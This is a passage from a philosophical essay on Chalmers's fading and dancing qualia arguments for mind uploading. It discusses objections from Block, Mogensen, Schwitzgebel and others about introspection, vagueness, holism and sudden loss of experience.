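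Chalmers's later view that the fading argument is stronger than the dancing argument looks right. Joe is mistaken about what he is experiencing now, so his case doesn't depend on comparing two moments, and a change in his memory can't explain his mistake. But the fading argument doesn't show that the experience of red stays the same. A person who asks whether they will feel the same things after uploading, and not just whether they will feel something, has to rely on the dancing argument, which Chalmers now considers weaker.

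### Speed, history and smaller gaps

Chalmers lists several cases that the switch thought experiment doesn't cover. He thinks none of them gives an opponent an attractive position, but he wasn't writing about real uploads, and some of these cases matter more for them than others.

The step-by-step argument doesn't rule out very small inversions. If a duplicate sees a slightly darker red than the original person, ten unnoticeable steps may be enough to produce the difference. Letting the switch control more of the brain rules out more of these inversions, but not all. At 20 or 25 percent, four or five unnoticeable changes would have to add up to the whole inversion. The share can't go much higher, because at around half the brain one could reasonably say that the switch creates a new person. Chalmers's better answer is that colour experience probably depends mostly on a small area. Engineers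 could then replace everything relevant in one step, and the person would fail to notice even a mild inversion that was large enough to be noticeable. Slightly darker reds would matter little to an upload anyway.

The argument also doesn't cover experiences that nobody is attending to. The colours at the edge of your vision might invert without your noticing, even in a normal state of mind. Chalmers replies that the colours would presumably have to flip back whenever you attended to them, and that a law of nature requiring this would be very odd.

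Speed matters more, because part of the appeal of uploading is that an upload might think much faster than a human. A circuit that runs a thousand times too fast won't work in a living brain, so we can't switch it in and out as the argument requires. Chalmers instead slows the fast system down and tests the slowed version. The only remaining possibility is that speed itself changes experience, and he thinks that would be arbitrary when nothing else can.

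Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, takes the possibility more seriously. He quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that electronic minds will think thousands to millions of times faster than biological ones. Much of what brains do unconsciously, such as working out the path of a tennis ball or keeping the body upright, is much faster than conscious thought. Agar wonders whether a process can be too fast to be conscious. If so, an accelerated upload might have no thoughts that last long enough to be experienced. Running more slowly could avoid this danger, but it would also remove much of the reason for giving up a biological brain.

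Agar presents this as an open question, and his examples don't do much to settle it. Catching a ball differs from deliberate thought in its organization as well as its speed. When an upload speeds up, everything in it speeds up together, so its deliberate thoughts are still slow compared with its reflexes. The fading argument can also help. Suppose an upload lives in a simulated world and both run one percent faster, then another one percent, and so on, reaching a thousandfold speed-up after about 700 steps. The upload keeps making the same judgments about its experience throughout, so if its experience fades, it ends up in Joe's position. Anyone who thinks Joe is impossible should think speed is harmless, but someone who doesn't would have a reason to run at human speed.

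The remaining possibility is that experience depends on a person's history. Chalmers imagines twins with identical bodies, one born in the Northern Hemisphere and one in the Southern, who see different colours because of where they were born. Flipping a switch can't change where someone was born, so the dancing argument doesn't apply to this case. He finds the idea implausible because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain.

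Some philosophers nonetheless believe that a system's history affects whether it has experiences. Michael Tye defends this view in "Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips", which Ian Phillips discusses in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, edited by Pautz and Stoljar. Tye thinks that Block's nation of people with radios has no experiences, but that a human whose neurons are replaced one by one with chips keeps having them. He thinks that a human also keeps having them in another of Block's thought experiments, where the person's atoms come to consist of tiny aliens in spacecraft that behave just like ordinary particles. Tye concludes that the best explanation for the difference is that the latter two began as ordinary humans.

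Phillips isn't convinced. If the people with radios copy only the broad outlines of human psychology, their lack of detailed organization explains the pattern without any appeal to history. If they copy a brain neuron by neuron, it is much less obvious that they lack experience. Block counted ten appeals to "plausibility" or related words in Tye's discussion of the chips.

Tye's view would give someone a reason to choose gradual uploading, since he thinks experience survives in that case. Its implications for scan-and-copy uploading are less clear. The copy has never been a living human, but every detail of it comes from one. Defenders of the view would have to decide whether that is the right kind of history for having experience.

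### Pain in place of red

An upload that saw red apples as blue but still called them red could live as well as anyone, but swapping its pleasure and pain would affect how well it lived.

Suppose a cook becomes an upload with an artificial body, and her pleasures and pains are swapped. When she touches a hot pan, she pulls her hand away, swears and asks for a painkiller, but the burn feels the way a hot bath used to feel. At dinner, every mouthful feels the way a burn used to, yet she calls the food delicious and takes a second helping. Her friends cook the same dish again, hoping to make her happy. If how well her life goes depends on how it feels, she would have been better off with no experience at all. Her doctors could not discover the swap, because she answers and chooses as a contented person would.

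The switch argument applies to the cook's pain just as it does to colour. On a scale from –10 for the worst pain to +10 for the greatest pleasure, her burn was at –8 and is now at +8. That is a change of 16 points, so at least one of the ten steps between the human cook and the upload must cover 1.6 points or more. If people can notice a difference of one point, a switch at that step would make her burn noticeably worse and better by turns while she went on swearing in exactly the same tone. If pleasure and pain depend on one small region, a single switch could take her from –8 to +8 and back.

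In one respect, the cook has less reason to fear inversion than someone worried about colour, because pain has to become less painful before it can turn into pleasure, whereas red can become blue by way of a purple that may be just as vivid. Somewhere near the middle of the series, she would feel almost nothing, or a mixture of pain and pleasure, and would judge that she was in agony. Joe makes the same mistake in the fading argument, so that argument counts against inversion here too. The end of the series is also stranger than it is with colour. "Red" may be only a name for whatever experience apples produce, but it is hard to see how the cook could be right that her burn is awful if she feels bliss.

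So a complete swap of pleasure and pain seems less likely than a swap of red and blue. The minor loopholes are more troubling for pain than for color, though. Little would be lost if uploading made every red slightly darker. But if it made every headache slightly worse, or added a faint background discomfort that the upload never attended to, the harm could continue for as long as the upload ran, without the upload ever asking anyone to stop it.

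## Whether a rational person could be wrong about their own experience

In the two replacement arguments, Joe and the person with the switch in their head end up badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers thinks rational people can't be this wrong. A critic who disagrees has little reason to accept either argument.

### What the premise says

Chalmers does not claim that people are infallible about their experience. The fading argument needs a more limited premise:

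*A conscious being that has the right concepts, is rational and attentive, and has no cognitive impairment can form roughly accurate judgments about what it is experiencing now.*

The dancing argument needs a further claim, that such a being can notice a large change in its experience.

The conditions rule out some easy counterexamples. A six-month-old baby may see red without having any concept of red, so it makes no judgment that could be right or wrong. Someone absorbed in a novel may not realise that they have been hearing a clock tick. The word "roughly" leaves room for small errors, such as failing to notice after a blink that a maroon wall looks slightly different. Chalmers presents the premise as a fact about our world and grants that the idea of a being like Joe is not contradictory.

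Chalmers supports the premise partly by pointing to familiar cases, in which people who are thinking clearly can usually say what they are experiencing. He also thinks that if the premise were false, consciousness and cognition would be connected "by only the most slender of threads".

The appeal to familiar cases is weaker than it looks. Nobody can directly compare another person's experience with what they say about it, so we check indirectly. If someone says that two reds look different, we can ask them to sort cards in those colors. If someone says that their hand hurts, we can see whether they avoid using it. Joe would pass all of these tests, so we could never have discovered a mistake like his through the observations that support the premise in ordinary people. Each of us can add that we seem to know our own experience well, but Joe would say the same about himself.

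Familiar cases also all involve living neurons, so they support more than one generalization. Block uses the example of microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose think consciousness depends on them. Block doesn't accept their theory, but he points out that familiar cases can't refute it, because everyone who has ever given an accurate report had microtubules.

Chalmers says that we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago. Block uses the same idea against him. A text message reading "Just ran out of milk" is normally good evidence that you used to have milk. If the world had begun a moment ago, the message would be misleading, and this isn't impossible just because nothing like it has happened before. Neither use of the comparison seems very persuasive. We have no particular reason to suspect that the world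 is new, but someone who thinks that experience depends on neurons has a definite reason to expect false reports when engineers remove the neurons and deliberately keep the reports the same.

### Patients who deny that they are blind

Some people are wrong about whether they can see. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, often from a stroke, leaves a patient blind even though their eyes still work. The patient insists they can see. They may describe a tie that the doctor isn't wearing, or walk into a door and blame the poor light. They believe what they say, and telling them they are blind doesn't usually convince them otherwise.

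Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why unnoticed blindness in a partial upload is so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, a real condition in which blind patients deny their blindness. Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form a person's beliefs break down, he says, the person might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. He thinks Joe has had no such breakdown.

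This reply protects the premise. Anton patients ignore available evidence, such as their bruises and what their relatives say, whereas Joe's claims about the basketball uniforms fit everything anyone could discover by looking, asking or measuring. It is also uncertain what Anton patients experience. Chalmers says only that they probably have no visual experience. If some have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, they are right that they are having visual experience but wrong about its source.

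But the reply shows less than Chalmers needs, because denial can be narrow. After a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, some patients insist that they have just raised an arm that hasn't moved. Patients who deny one deficit may complain about others. Block thinks that some of the paralysed patients may experience the arm as still while claiming that it is moving. He admits that they are not fully rational about their paralysis, since they try to walk and fall over, and that in the videos he has seen, nobody asked them whether it felt as though the arm was moving. These cases don't refute the premise either, but they suggest that a conscious person can lose the ability to judge one thing accurately while thinking well about most others. A biological theorist could say that Joe has an impairment that affects only his judgments about experience.

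### Whether anything is the matter with Joe

Chalmers denies that Joe has any impairment, because Joe's organization is the same as a healthy person's. Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question, and Mogensen finds the objection understandable. A healthy person's pale pink experience normally leads to the judgment that something looks pale pink, but Joe's leads to the judgment that something looks bright red. Joe's introspection is failing completely if working well requires producing true judgments about experience, but it is fine if responding to signals in the usual way is enough. Chalmers needs the second standard, but the obvious reason to prefer it is functionalism, which is what he is arguing for.

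The same problem affects the claim that Joe is rational. He takes account of everything he can see, hear and remember, in the sense that his brain processes it normally. But if his experience is evidence, he is ignoring the best evidence of what he is experiencing.

Chalmers could drop the word "impairment" and list the conditions that make people unreliable about their experience, such as distraction and self-deception. Block would then ask why having silicon chips in place of neurons isn't on the list. Anyone who leaves it off assumes that chips don't interfere with introspection, which is part of what the argument is supposed to show.

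A better defence would point out that the known failures of introspection involve differences in processing. The brains of distracted people and people with Anton syndrome handle information differently from an attentive person's brain. If every known failure involves some such difference, Joe would be the first exception. This defence doesn't assume functionalism. However, nobody has studied a person whose brain changed its material while its processing stayed exactly the same, so the record could not have included a failure like Joe's. Mogensen says that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and he wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired the argument. For now, Block's objection seems to leave the premise plausible for ordinary people but unsupported for Joe.

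### Mistakes in healthy people

People with healthy brains also miss large changes. In one kind of change blindness, you are talking to someone, a different person takes their place during a brief interruption, and you carry on without noticing. Schwitzgebel thinks such cases should make us less sure that we would notice big changes in our experience.

It isn't clear how much the change blindness experiments show. If you never took in the first person's face in detail, your experience may not have changed much when the second person appeared. To notice the swap, you would also have to remember the first face. Change blindness therefore gives some support to a critic of the dancing argument, but it has little bearing on Joe, whose mistake doesn't involve memory.

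A disagreement about how much people normally experience is closer to Joe's case. Some people say that they see, hear and feel a great deal all the time, including their shoes when they aren't thinking about their feet, while others say that they experience only one or a few things at once. Schwitzgebel argues that the two groups really disagree, rather than just having very different experiences. If he is right, some of them are radically wrong about their own experience. The mistake would be easy to make, because checking whether you feel your shoes may create the feeling, just as opening a fridge turns on the light. But these mistakes are about things outside a person's attention, whereas Joe is looking straight at the uniforms.

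Some scientific theories also allow for experiences that a person cannot report. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that people see something consciously when later areas of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Mogensen explains that this can happen within small regions at the back of the brain, and that the person may be unable to report the experience. Mudrik (2025) lists Lamme among the proponents of four leading theories who took part in a 2022 debate hosted by the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

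An experiment by the psychologist George Sperling shows why someone might find this separation attractive. Sperling briefly showed people a grid of twelve letters. They could name only about four, though they felt they had seen all twelve. If a tone sounded just after the grid vanished to indicate which row to report, they could name most of the letters in that row, whichever row it was. Block takes results like this as evidence that people experience more than they can report at one time. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He thinks all the letters may be briefly available to thought, and that the limit is in working memory.

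More experiments may not settle the matter quickly. Block, in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, asks how researchers could separate the brain's basis for experience from the mechanisms that let people report it, since they usually learn what someone is experiencing by asking, which involves both. Mudrik also cites research showing that an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results.

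If Lamme is right, a person's judgments about their experience can fail to match it even when their brain is healthy, so a mismatch in Joe would be less surprising. But Joe's mismatch is much bigger than that of Sperling's subjects, who failed to name some letters, because he confidently misdescribes almost everything he sees, hears and feels.

Other theories, such as global workspace theory, favour the premise. On that theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and report, so a person could hardly be as wrong about their experience as Joe is. But people who accept the theory in its usual form already think organization is what matters for consciousness, so they don't need the fading argument. Mogensen keeps the premise but resists the argument by treating experience as holistic.

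### Believing Joe but not Robot

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks why anyone who distrusts Robot's reports of experience should trust Joe's. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who suspect that Robot, whose brain is silicon, could say "I see bright red" without seeing anything. But he asks them to rely on the reports of Joe, whose brain is half silicon. They could start with the original person and extend their trust forward through the series, or start with Robot and extend their distrust backward. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to prefer the first approach.

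Chalmers has a partial answer. His premise applies only to conscious beings, and by hypothesis Joe is conscious and Robot isn't, so he can consistently trust Joe and distrust Robot. But the chips do the same thing in both. If the chips in Robot's visual cortex can send out the usual signals without any experience of red, the same chips can mislead Joe's introspection. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green: you will think the tree is green, however good your eyesight is.

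Some philosophers would reject this comparison because a person sees a tree by means of light but, they think, is aware of their own experience directly. On one such view, a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, so it can't be wrong. Schwitzgebel replies that a sceptic would then just doubt instead whether Joe is really introspecting or merely producing the same words as someone who is.

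Schwitzgebel accepts Chalmers's conclusion that silicon brains would have experience, but for a different reason. The universe probably contains many intelligent species built very differently from us, and he thinks humans would be remarkably lucky to be among the few made of the right material. He also grants that it would be more elegant if Joe and Robot were both conscious and both right about their experience, but the people Chalmers is trying to persuade suspect that nature is less elegant than that.

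### Schneider's chip test

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed turning the replacement story into a practical test. Doctors temporarily suppress the activity in one small region of your brain and let a silicon chip do its work, while you pay attention to your experience. If part of your experience goes missing, you tell the doctors and they stop. If everything seems normal, they continue with the next region. If they replace your whole brain this way and you never notice a loss, Schneider thinks we have good reason to believe that silicon can support consciousness. A single failure could be due to a faulty chip or a bad connection, so only a long run of failures would suggest that silicon can't support it.

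Schneider doesn't trust what a person with an entirely silicon brain says about their experience. She notes that human brains already do a lot of sophisticated work unconsciously, such as much of the work of driving a familiar car, and she worries that a silicon brain might do all of its work unconsciously. But she does trust someone who has had only one small region replaced, because she thinks consciousness depends on many regions and wouldn't vanish with one of them. Any loss should then be small enough that the person could still notice and report it.

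Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that Schneider's chip test has an "audience problem". People who already think silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and people who doubt this shouldn't find it convincing. Suppose a well-made chip replaces the region of your brain that produces the feeling of thirst. The chip sends the usual signals to the rest of your brain, so you would conclude that you still feel thirsty even if the feeling had gone.

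Schneider hopes that replacing the brain in small steps will make losses easier to catch. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that people sometimes make mistakes more easily when they slide into them gradually. Small steps also don't help if the chip sends the right signals at every step.

Even after the doctors switch the living region back on, the patient's memories would not reveal whether an experience had disappeared during the test. After a general anaesthetic, people realise that they were unconscious partly because they can't remember anything. But here the chip has sent all the usual signals to the parts of the brain that form memories, so a patient whose thirst disappeared during the test would remember having been thirsty throughout.

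### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, makes the problem precise. Let *S* be the hypothesis that a person's experience has survived the replacement, and let *R* be the report "nothing has changed". Once we have heard the report, the probability of *S* should be

$$P(S \mid R)=\frac{P(R \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R \mid S)\,P(S)+P(R \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

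A perfect duplicate is equally likely to give the report whether or not experience survived, so $P(R \mid S)=P(R \mid \text{not } S)$. These terms cancel in Bayes' theorem, and since the probabilities of *S* and not *S* add up to 1, $P(S \mid R)=P(S)$. Anyone who was 60 percent confident that experience survived before hearing the report should still be 60 percent confident afterwards, however many perfect duplicates give the same report.

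The probability can still be high. A functionalist who starts at 95 percent stays at 95 percent. Reports about experience can also still be useful. When a friend tells you that her headache has gone, you learn something, because in an ordinary brain a headache that goes away also stops affecting what the person says.

The same reasoning seems to make other people's reports useless as evidence that they are conscious at all, since a person with a normal brain and no experience would also say that they were conscious. This isn't much of a problem. We are confident that other people are conscious mainly because they are so much like us, in biology as well as organization, and their reports then help us work out what they are experiencing.

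Partial uploads may be in a better position. If your experience has survived, you have the vivid red itself as evidence. Joe lacks it, though he would also claim to have it.

Such reports might still convince almost everyone, as Chalmers predicts for partial uploads. They might also convince the people who give them. Chalmers says that if the switch were in his own head, he would become even more sure that organization determines experience.

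This confidence would spread, because each new partial upload would tell their friends that the procedure is safe. A society could come to agree that replacement preserves experience without having learned anything about whether it does.

### What imperfect replacements would reveal

Real replacements would probably have faults, and some patients might say that something had changed. Their reports would then provide evidence, but only about some of the ways experience could be lost.

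Suppose that before a trial we think there is a 60 percent chance that a patient's experience will stay intact, a 20 percent chance that the chip will damage it by sending the wrong signals, and a 20 percent chance that the chip will send the right signals but fail to support experience because it is made of silicon. Suppose also that 95 percent of patients complain if the signals are wrong, and that 5 percent complain even if the signals are right, perhaps because they are nervous. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the reports would work as evidence.

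| What happened to experience | Before the trial | After "nothing has changed" | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed intact | 60% | 74% | 13% |
| Wrong signals damaged it | 20% | 1% | 83% |
| Right signals, but silicon can't support it | 20% | 25% | 4% |

A favourable report raises the chance that experience is intact, but only by nearly ruling out wrong signals. For the same reason, it also raises the chance of a loss due to silicon itself. Intact experience remains three times as likely as a loss due to silicon, whatever the patient says.

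So if the chips were imperfect, engineers could use the patients' reports to keep improving them until the complaints stopped. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a similar, more modest use for Schneider's test. Some theorists think consciousness depends on how the brain's parts interact at a scale between single cells and outward behaviour. They might worry that an uploaded brain could behave normally while working quite differently inside, for instance by passing most signals forward with little feedback. Replacing a brain gradually could expose the difference, because each chip would have to work with the remaining living tissue.

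The complaints would be harder to explain if engineers had checked every signal leaving the chips and found nothing wrong, but patient after patient still said that everything had lost its colour. Something other than those signals would have to be affecting what the patients said. Perhaps neurons influence each other in a way the engineers had overlooked, or perhaps experience itself affects the brain in a way the chips fail to reproduce. Either way, the chips would not do everything that neurons do, so the patients would not be functional duplicates of their former selves. Their complaints would be a good reason to stop using the chips, but would not refute Chalmers's principle.

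## Vague boundaries, holism and sudden loss of experience

Block resists the fading argument by denying its premise about introspection. Mogensen grants that premise but disputes the claim that experience must either fade or suddenly vanish somewhere between the person and Robot. He thinks the middle of the series could be a vague case instead. The standard puzzle about vague cases, which concerns heaps of sand, also suggests a simpler objection to Chalmers, but that objection fails.

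### Heaps of sand

A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But if we apply that rule 999,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". It gives us reason to be suspicious of other arguments that reach their conclusion through many small steps that each look harmless.

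Some versions of the replacement argument rely on induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which treats the argument as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, presents it this way. Replacing one neuron with a chip is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness stays the same. Doctors repeat the step until no neurons are left, so the silicon brain must be conscious too. A critic can reply, as with the puzzle about the heap, that many negligible changes can add up to a large one.

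Chalmers's own version of the fading qualia argument doesn't rely on the sorites rule that replacing a single neuron can't end a person's experience, because he accepts a continuum between full experience and none and argues separately that nobody could be in the middle of it. Mogensen points out that if experience can fade to nothing, replacing some particular neuron could take a person from very faint experience to none, which the rule would forbid.

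However, Chalmers assumes that Joe, the person in the middle of the series, would have pale, muffled experience. When a heap has lost most of its sand, it is unclear whether it is still a heap, but that doesn't make it a fainter kind of heap. Similarly, it might be unclear whether Joe has experience.

### Neither present nor absent

In Mogensen's account, the person at the start of the series definitely has a vivid experience of the basketball game, and Robot definitely has no experience. For Joe, who is between them, it is indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience. "Indeterminate" here means that the facts don't settle the question, not merely that nobody knows the answer. So Joe never sees pale pink uniforms or hears the crowd as a distant rumble.

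Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, though it depicts Aristotle throughout.

A biological theorist could think of experience in the same way. Suppose that experience is a kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. Mogensen cites evidence that conscious experience involves coordinated activity across much of the brain, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly". (Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain structures couldn't be conscious.) Watching the game would then be a particular pattern of brain activity. The chips preserve the form of this pattern, so no other pattern replaces it. But it becomes less and less clear whether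 the pattern is still *brain* activity, because nothing fixes exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural.

### A series with numbers

Mogensen first assumes that vague statements can have *truth-value gaps*, meaning they can be neither true nor false. Supervaluationism is one way to develop this assumption. It holds that a vague term has many permissible sharpenings, each of which draws an exact line somewhere among the borderline cases. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Some supervaluationists add that a statement is truer the more sharpenings it is true on.

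Suppose that the permissible cut-offs for "brain activity" are spread evenly from 30 to 80 percent of the brain replaced. These figures are invented. On a cut-off of 60 percent, for instance, Joe has the original experience until engineers have replaced 60 percent of his brain, and then he has none. When they have replaced *r* percent, with *r* between 30 and 80, the share of cut-offs on which he still has the experience is

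$$\frac{80-r}{50}$$

| Share of brain replaced | Share of cut-offs on which Joe has the vivid experience | "Joe has the vivid experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | True |
| 40% | 80% | Neither true nor false |
| 55% | 50% | Neither true nor false |
| 70% | 20% | Neither true nor false |
| 85% | 0% | False |

At 55 percent, it is half true that Joe has a vivid experience. This does not mean that he has a half-vivid experience, because "Joe has a paler experience" is false wherever the cut-off is drawn.

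The claim that the experience is there at 55 percent and gone at 56 percent is true only on cut-offs between those two figures. These are 2 percent of the total, so the claim is not true. About 50 billion of the brain's hundred billion neurons fall in the grey area, so for each of them, the claim that experience ends with that neuron is true on only about one cut-off in 50 billion. In this sense, experience doesn't suddenly disappear at any step.

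Joe doesn't make the mistake about his experience that Chalmers finds implausible, either. On some cut-offs he has the full experience and describes it correctly, and on the others he has no experience, like Robot. So "Joe is conscious and badly wrong about his experience" is false on every cut-off.

The switch in the dancing qualia argument doesn't change this. If it takes Joe from 50 to 60 percent silicon and back, the share of cut-offs on which he has the experience falls from 60 to 40 percent and then returns to 60. His experience disappears and returns on a fifth of the cut-offs, and there is no cut-off on which he stays conscious while his experience changes.

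Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious, and he will be wrong. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry a biological theorist, who already accepts that Robot makes the same false claim. Chalmers defends his premise as a generalization from familiar cases, but there are no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness to generalize from.

Mogensen's reply helps only someone who thinks that silicon supports no experience of its own. If a person with a silicon brain saw blue where a person with a living brain sees red, some people in the series would have an experience different from the original person's, and the switch argument would still apply to them.

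Every cut-off places the end of experience at some step, so "Experience ends at some step or other" is true on all of them. A supervaluationist therefore has to accept that experience ends at some step, even though it is not true of any particular step that experience ends there. Many people find this hard to accept, and Mogensen offers them a second reply, which allows experience to end at a definite step.

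### Whether consciousness can be vague

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle and Tye, have the intuition that there can't be borderline cases of consciousness. It seems that either there is something it is like to be a creature or there isn't, however faint or simple the experience.

Simon argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases. He holds that any borderline case of any term can be described in a way that would show a competent speaker what makes it borderline. For "bald", a description of how much hair a man has is enough. But if zombies are conceivable, a physical description of a creature seems to leave open whether it has experience, so the description can't show that the creature is a borderline case.

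Physical theories of consciousness, however, give a reason to think that consciousness can be vague. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness Through the Looking Glass*, a review of a book by Tye, lists several processes on which consciousness might depend, such as feedback loops between neurons or the integration of information. These processes come in degrees, and any exact threshold for consciousness would be arbitrary. If consciousness depends on such a process, it should have borderline cases too. Mogensen adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who assumes without argument that consciousness is sharp comes close to begging the question against biological theories.

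Mogensen also appeals to evolution. The path from single-celled organisms to humans took billions of years of small changes, and he finds it incredible that one of them separated unconscious from conscious life. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly describes experience as coming into being gradually, along with sensing, acting and learning. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of an AI system that makes a piece of information available to only some of its processes. On global workspace theory, that information could be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious.

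These arguments make it plausible that borderline consciousness exists, but Joe would be an unusual example of it. The first animals with borderline experience presumably had simple nervous systems and were on the border between no experience and very simple experience. Joe would be on the border between no experience and the experience of a packed basketball arena, with nothing simpler in between. His brain also functions exactly as it always has, unlike a workspace that shares information with only some processes. There are no examples like this in evolution, so the case for Joe's indeterminacy depends almost entirely on identifying experience with brain activity.

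That identification also affects how strange the indeterminacy seems. The ordinary meaning of "brain" can easily leave open whether Joe has one, but it is harder to see how it could leave open whether his head hurts. A biological theorist can reply that if a headache is a kind of brain activity, these are the same question. Someone who thinks the brain *produces* experience according to a law of nature, as Chalmers does, can't give this reply. They would need a law about how much living tissue it takes to produce experience, and the vagueness of the word "brain" wouldn't help them state it.

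### A sentence in fainter and fainter pencil

Epistemicists hold that vague terms have exact cut-offs that we can't discover. On their view, removing one particular grain turns a heap into something else, and if experience is brain activity, replacing one particular neuron ends it. Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than Chalmers suggests.

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly down a page, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. Although the writing gradually fades, every sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow, until suddenly there is no description.

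Philosophers call the marks on the page a *vehicle* and what they represent about Teru's socks their *content*. Experience has content too, since it presents the world as being a certain way. Mogensen suggests that replacement degrades only the vehicle, so Joe's experience presents the uniforms as bright red until the vehicle is too degraded to present anything.

Joe could be conscious throughout this decline without noticing it. When you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you usually end up attending to the sky. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Mogensen needs only a weak version, on which we notice only rarely or with difficulty anything about an experience except its content. If the content stays the same, it isn't surprising that Joe misses the change. The headache is a harder case, because when people attend to a pain, they seem to be attending to the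 experience itself.

The pencil example shows that content can disappear without first becoming dim, which removes one reason for thinking that a sudden loss must follow a long fade. But it doesn't show that the chips would degrade anything. If the pencil marks were replaced with ink, one speck at a time, the sentence would be as easy to read at the end as at the beginning. Chalmers would say that a brain gradually turning into silicon is like this, since every signal is as strong as before. Anyone who compares it to fading pencil is already assuming that only living tissue can be the vehicle. Mogensen is entitled to that assumption when defending a biological theory against the charge of absurdity, but the comparison gives nobody else a reason to accept the theory.

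### Replacing only the visual neurons

Both of Mogensen's replies require that Joe never has a different experience from the original. That sounds reasonable if the engineers pick neurons at random. But suppose they start with all the neurons that carry visual information. One might expect a biological theorist to say that Joe can no longer see but still hears the crowd and feels his headache. Joe would then be conscious and claim to see bright uniforms while having no visual experience, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers thinks impossible.

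Mogensen avoids this result with a principle he calls *neural holism*: the parts of the brain that encode particular experiences, such as a sound or a pain, produce those experiences only as parts of a larger, integrated pattern of brain activity. The neurons for Joe's headache are all still alive, but they now belong to a pattern that runs through both neurons and chips. If that pattern counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, including the colours. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all, not even the headache. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he experiences anything.

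Neural holism follows from a more general view, *phenomenal holism*, if we identify a person's whole experience with a pattern of brain activity and particular experiences with parts of that pattern. Phenomenal holism says that a pain or a sound is conscious only because it is part of the person's whole experience at that moment. This would explain why your experiences at any one time seem to form a single experience. In Mogensen's version, the same pain can continue while the rest of your experience changes, but it must always be part of some larger experience, just as a sound wave can pass from air into water but always needs something to travel through.

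Mogensen explains why it doesn't follow that people who lose their sight through brain damage lose their other experiences too. The surviving parts of a blind person's brain form a complete pattern of their own, made entirely of neurons and containing no visual information, whereas Joe's living neurons belong to a pattern that contains visual information and is partly made of silicon.

But this answer has an odd consequence. Suppose visual neurons make up 40 percent of the relevant brain tissue, and a woman who has lost all of hers is blind and definitely has a headache. Surgeons now give her a perfect silicon replacement. On the cut-offs used earlier, the statement that she has a headache goes from true to only 80 percent true, although the surgeons haven't touched any neuron involved in pain. If they turn the implant off, she definitely has a headache again. A biological theorist who rejected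 holism could say that her headache continues and her sight doesn't come back. That answer is simpler and seems more natural, but it implies that she would be wrong when she said she could see.

So how hard Mogensen's reply is to accept depends on whether holism is true, and he poses a dilemma for defenders of the fading argument. If they accept holism, as Chalmers does with some caveats, they can't use the argument to refute biological theories. If they reject it, their reason may well be a local theory like Lamme's, which allows for experiences that people can't report and so undermines the premise Chalmers needs to rule out Joe.

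Mogensen admits that someone who agreed with the philosopher Geoffrey Lee might be able to keep the premise about introspection and use it against biological theories. Lee rejects holism without relying on a local theory, and he thinks that even global workspace theory allows experiences to be built up from separately conscious parts. Mogensen replies that Lee's objections are aimed at stronger forms of holism than his own.

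The dilemma is also a problem for biological theorists. Block, whom Mogensen calls arguably the most prominent of them, favours a theory much like Lamme's. He therefore can't easily use Mogensen's defence, and has to accept that people like Joe could be badly wrong.

### A model in which experience collapses

Sebastián and Martínez defend sudden disappearance without appealing to vagueness. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), they argue that Chalmers falls into a "gradualist trap" by assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Many systems spend most of their time in or near a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can make that state disappear.

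They illustrate this with an equation for the vividness of a person's experience, *H*, which depends on a quantity *L* that represents the number of active neurons:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=LH+H^3-H^5$$

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes over time. *L* has to be a rescaled count, because the interesting values are negative. Vividness stays constant where the right side equals zero. One such value is always *H* = 0, or no experience. The others satisfy

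$$H^2=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1+4L}}{2}$$

With the plus sign, this gives a stable level of vivid experience, to which *H* returns after a small disturbance. That level is 1 when *L* is 0, and it drops to about 0.85 at *L* = –0.2, 0.77 at –0.24 and 0.71 at –1/4. Below –1/4, the expression under the square root is negative, so the stable level no longer exists and vividness falls to zero.

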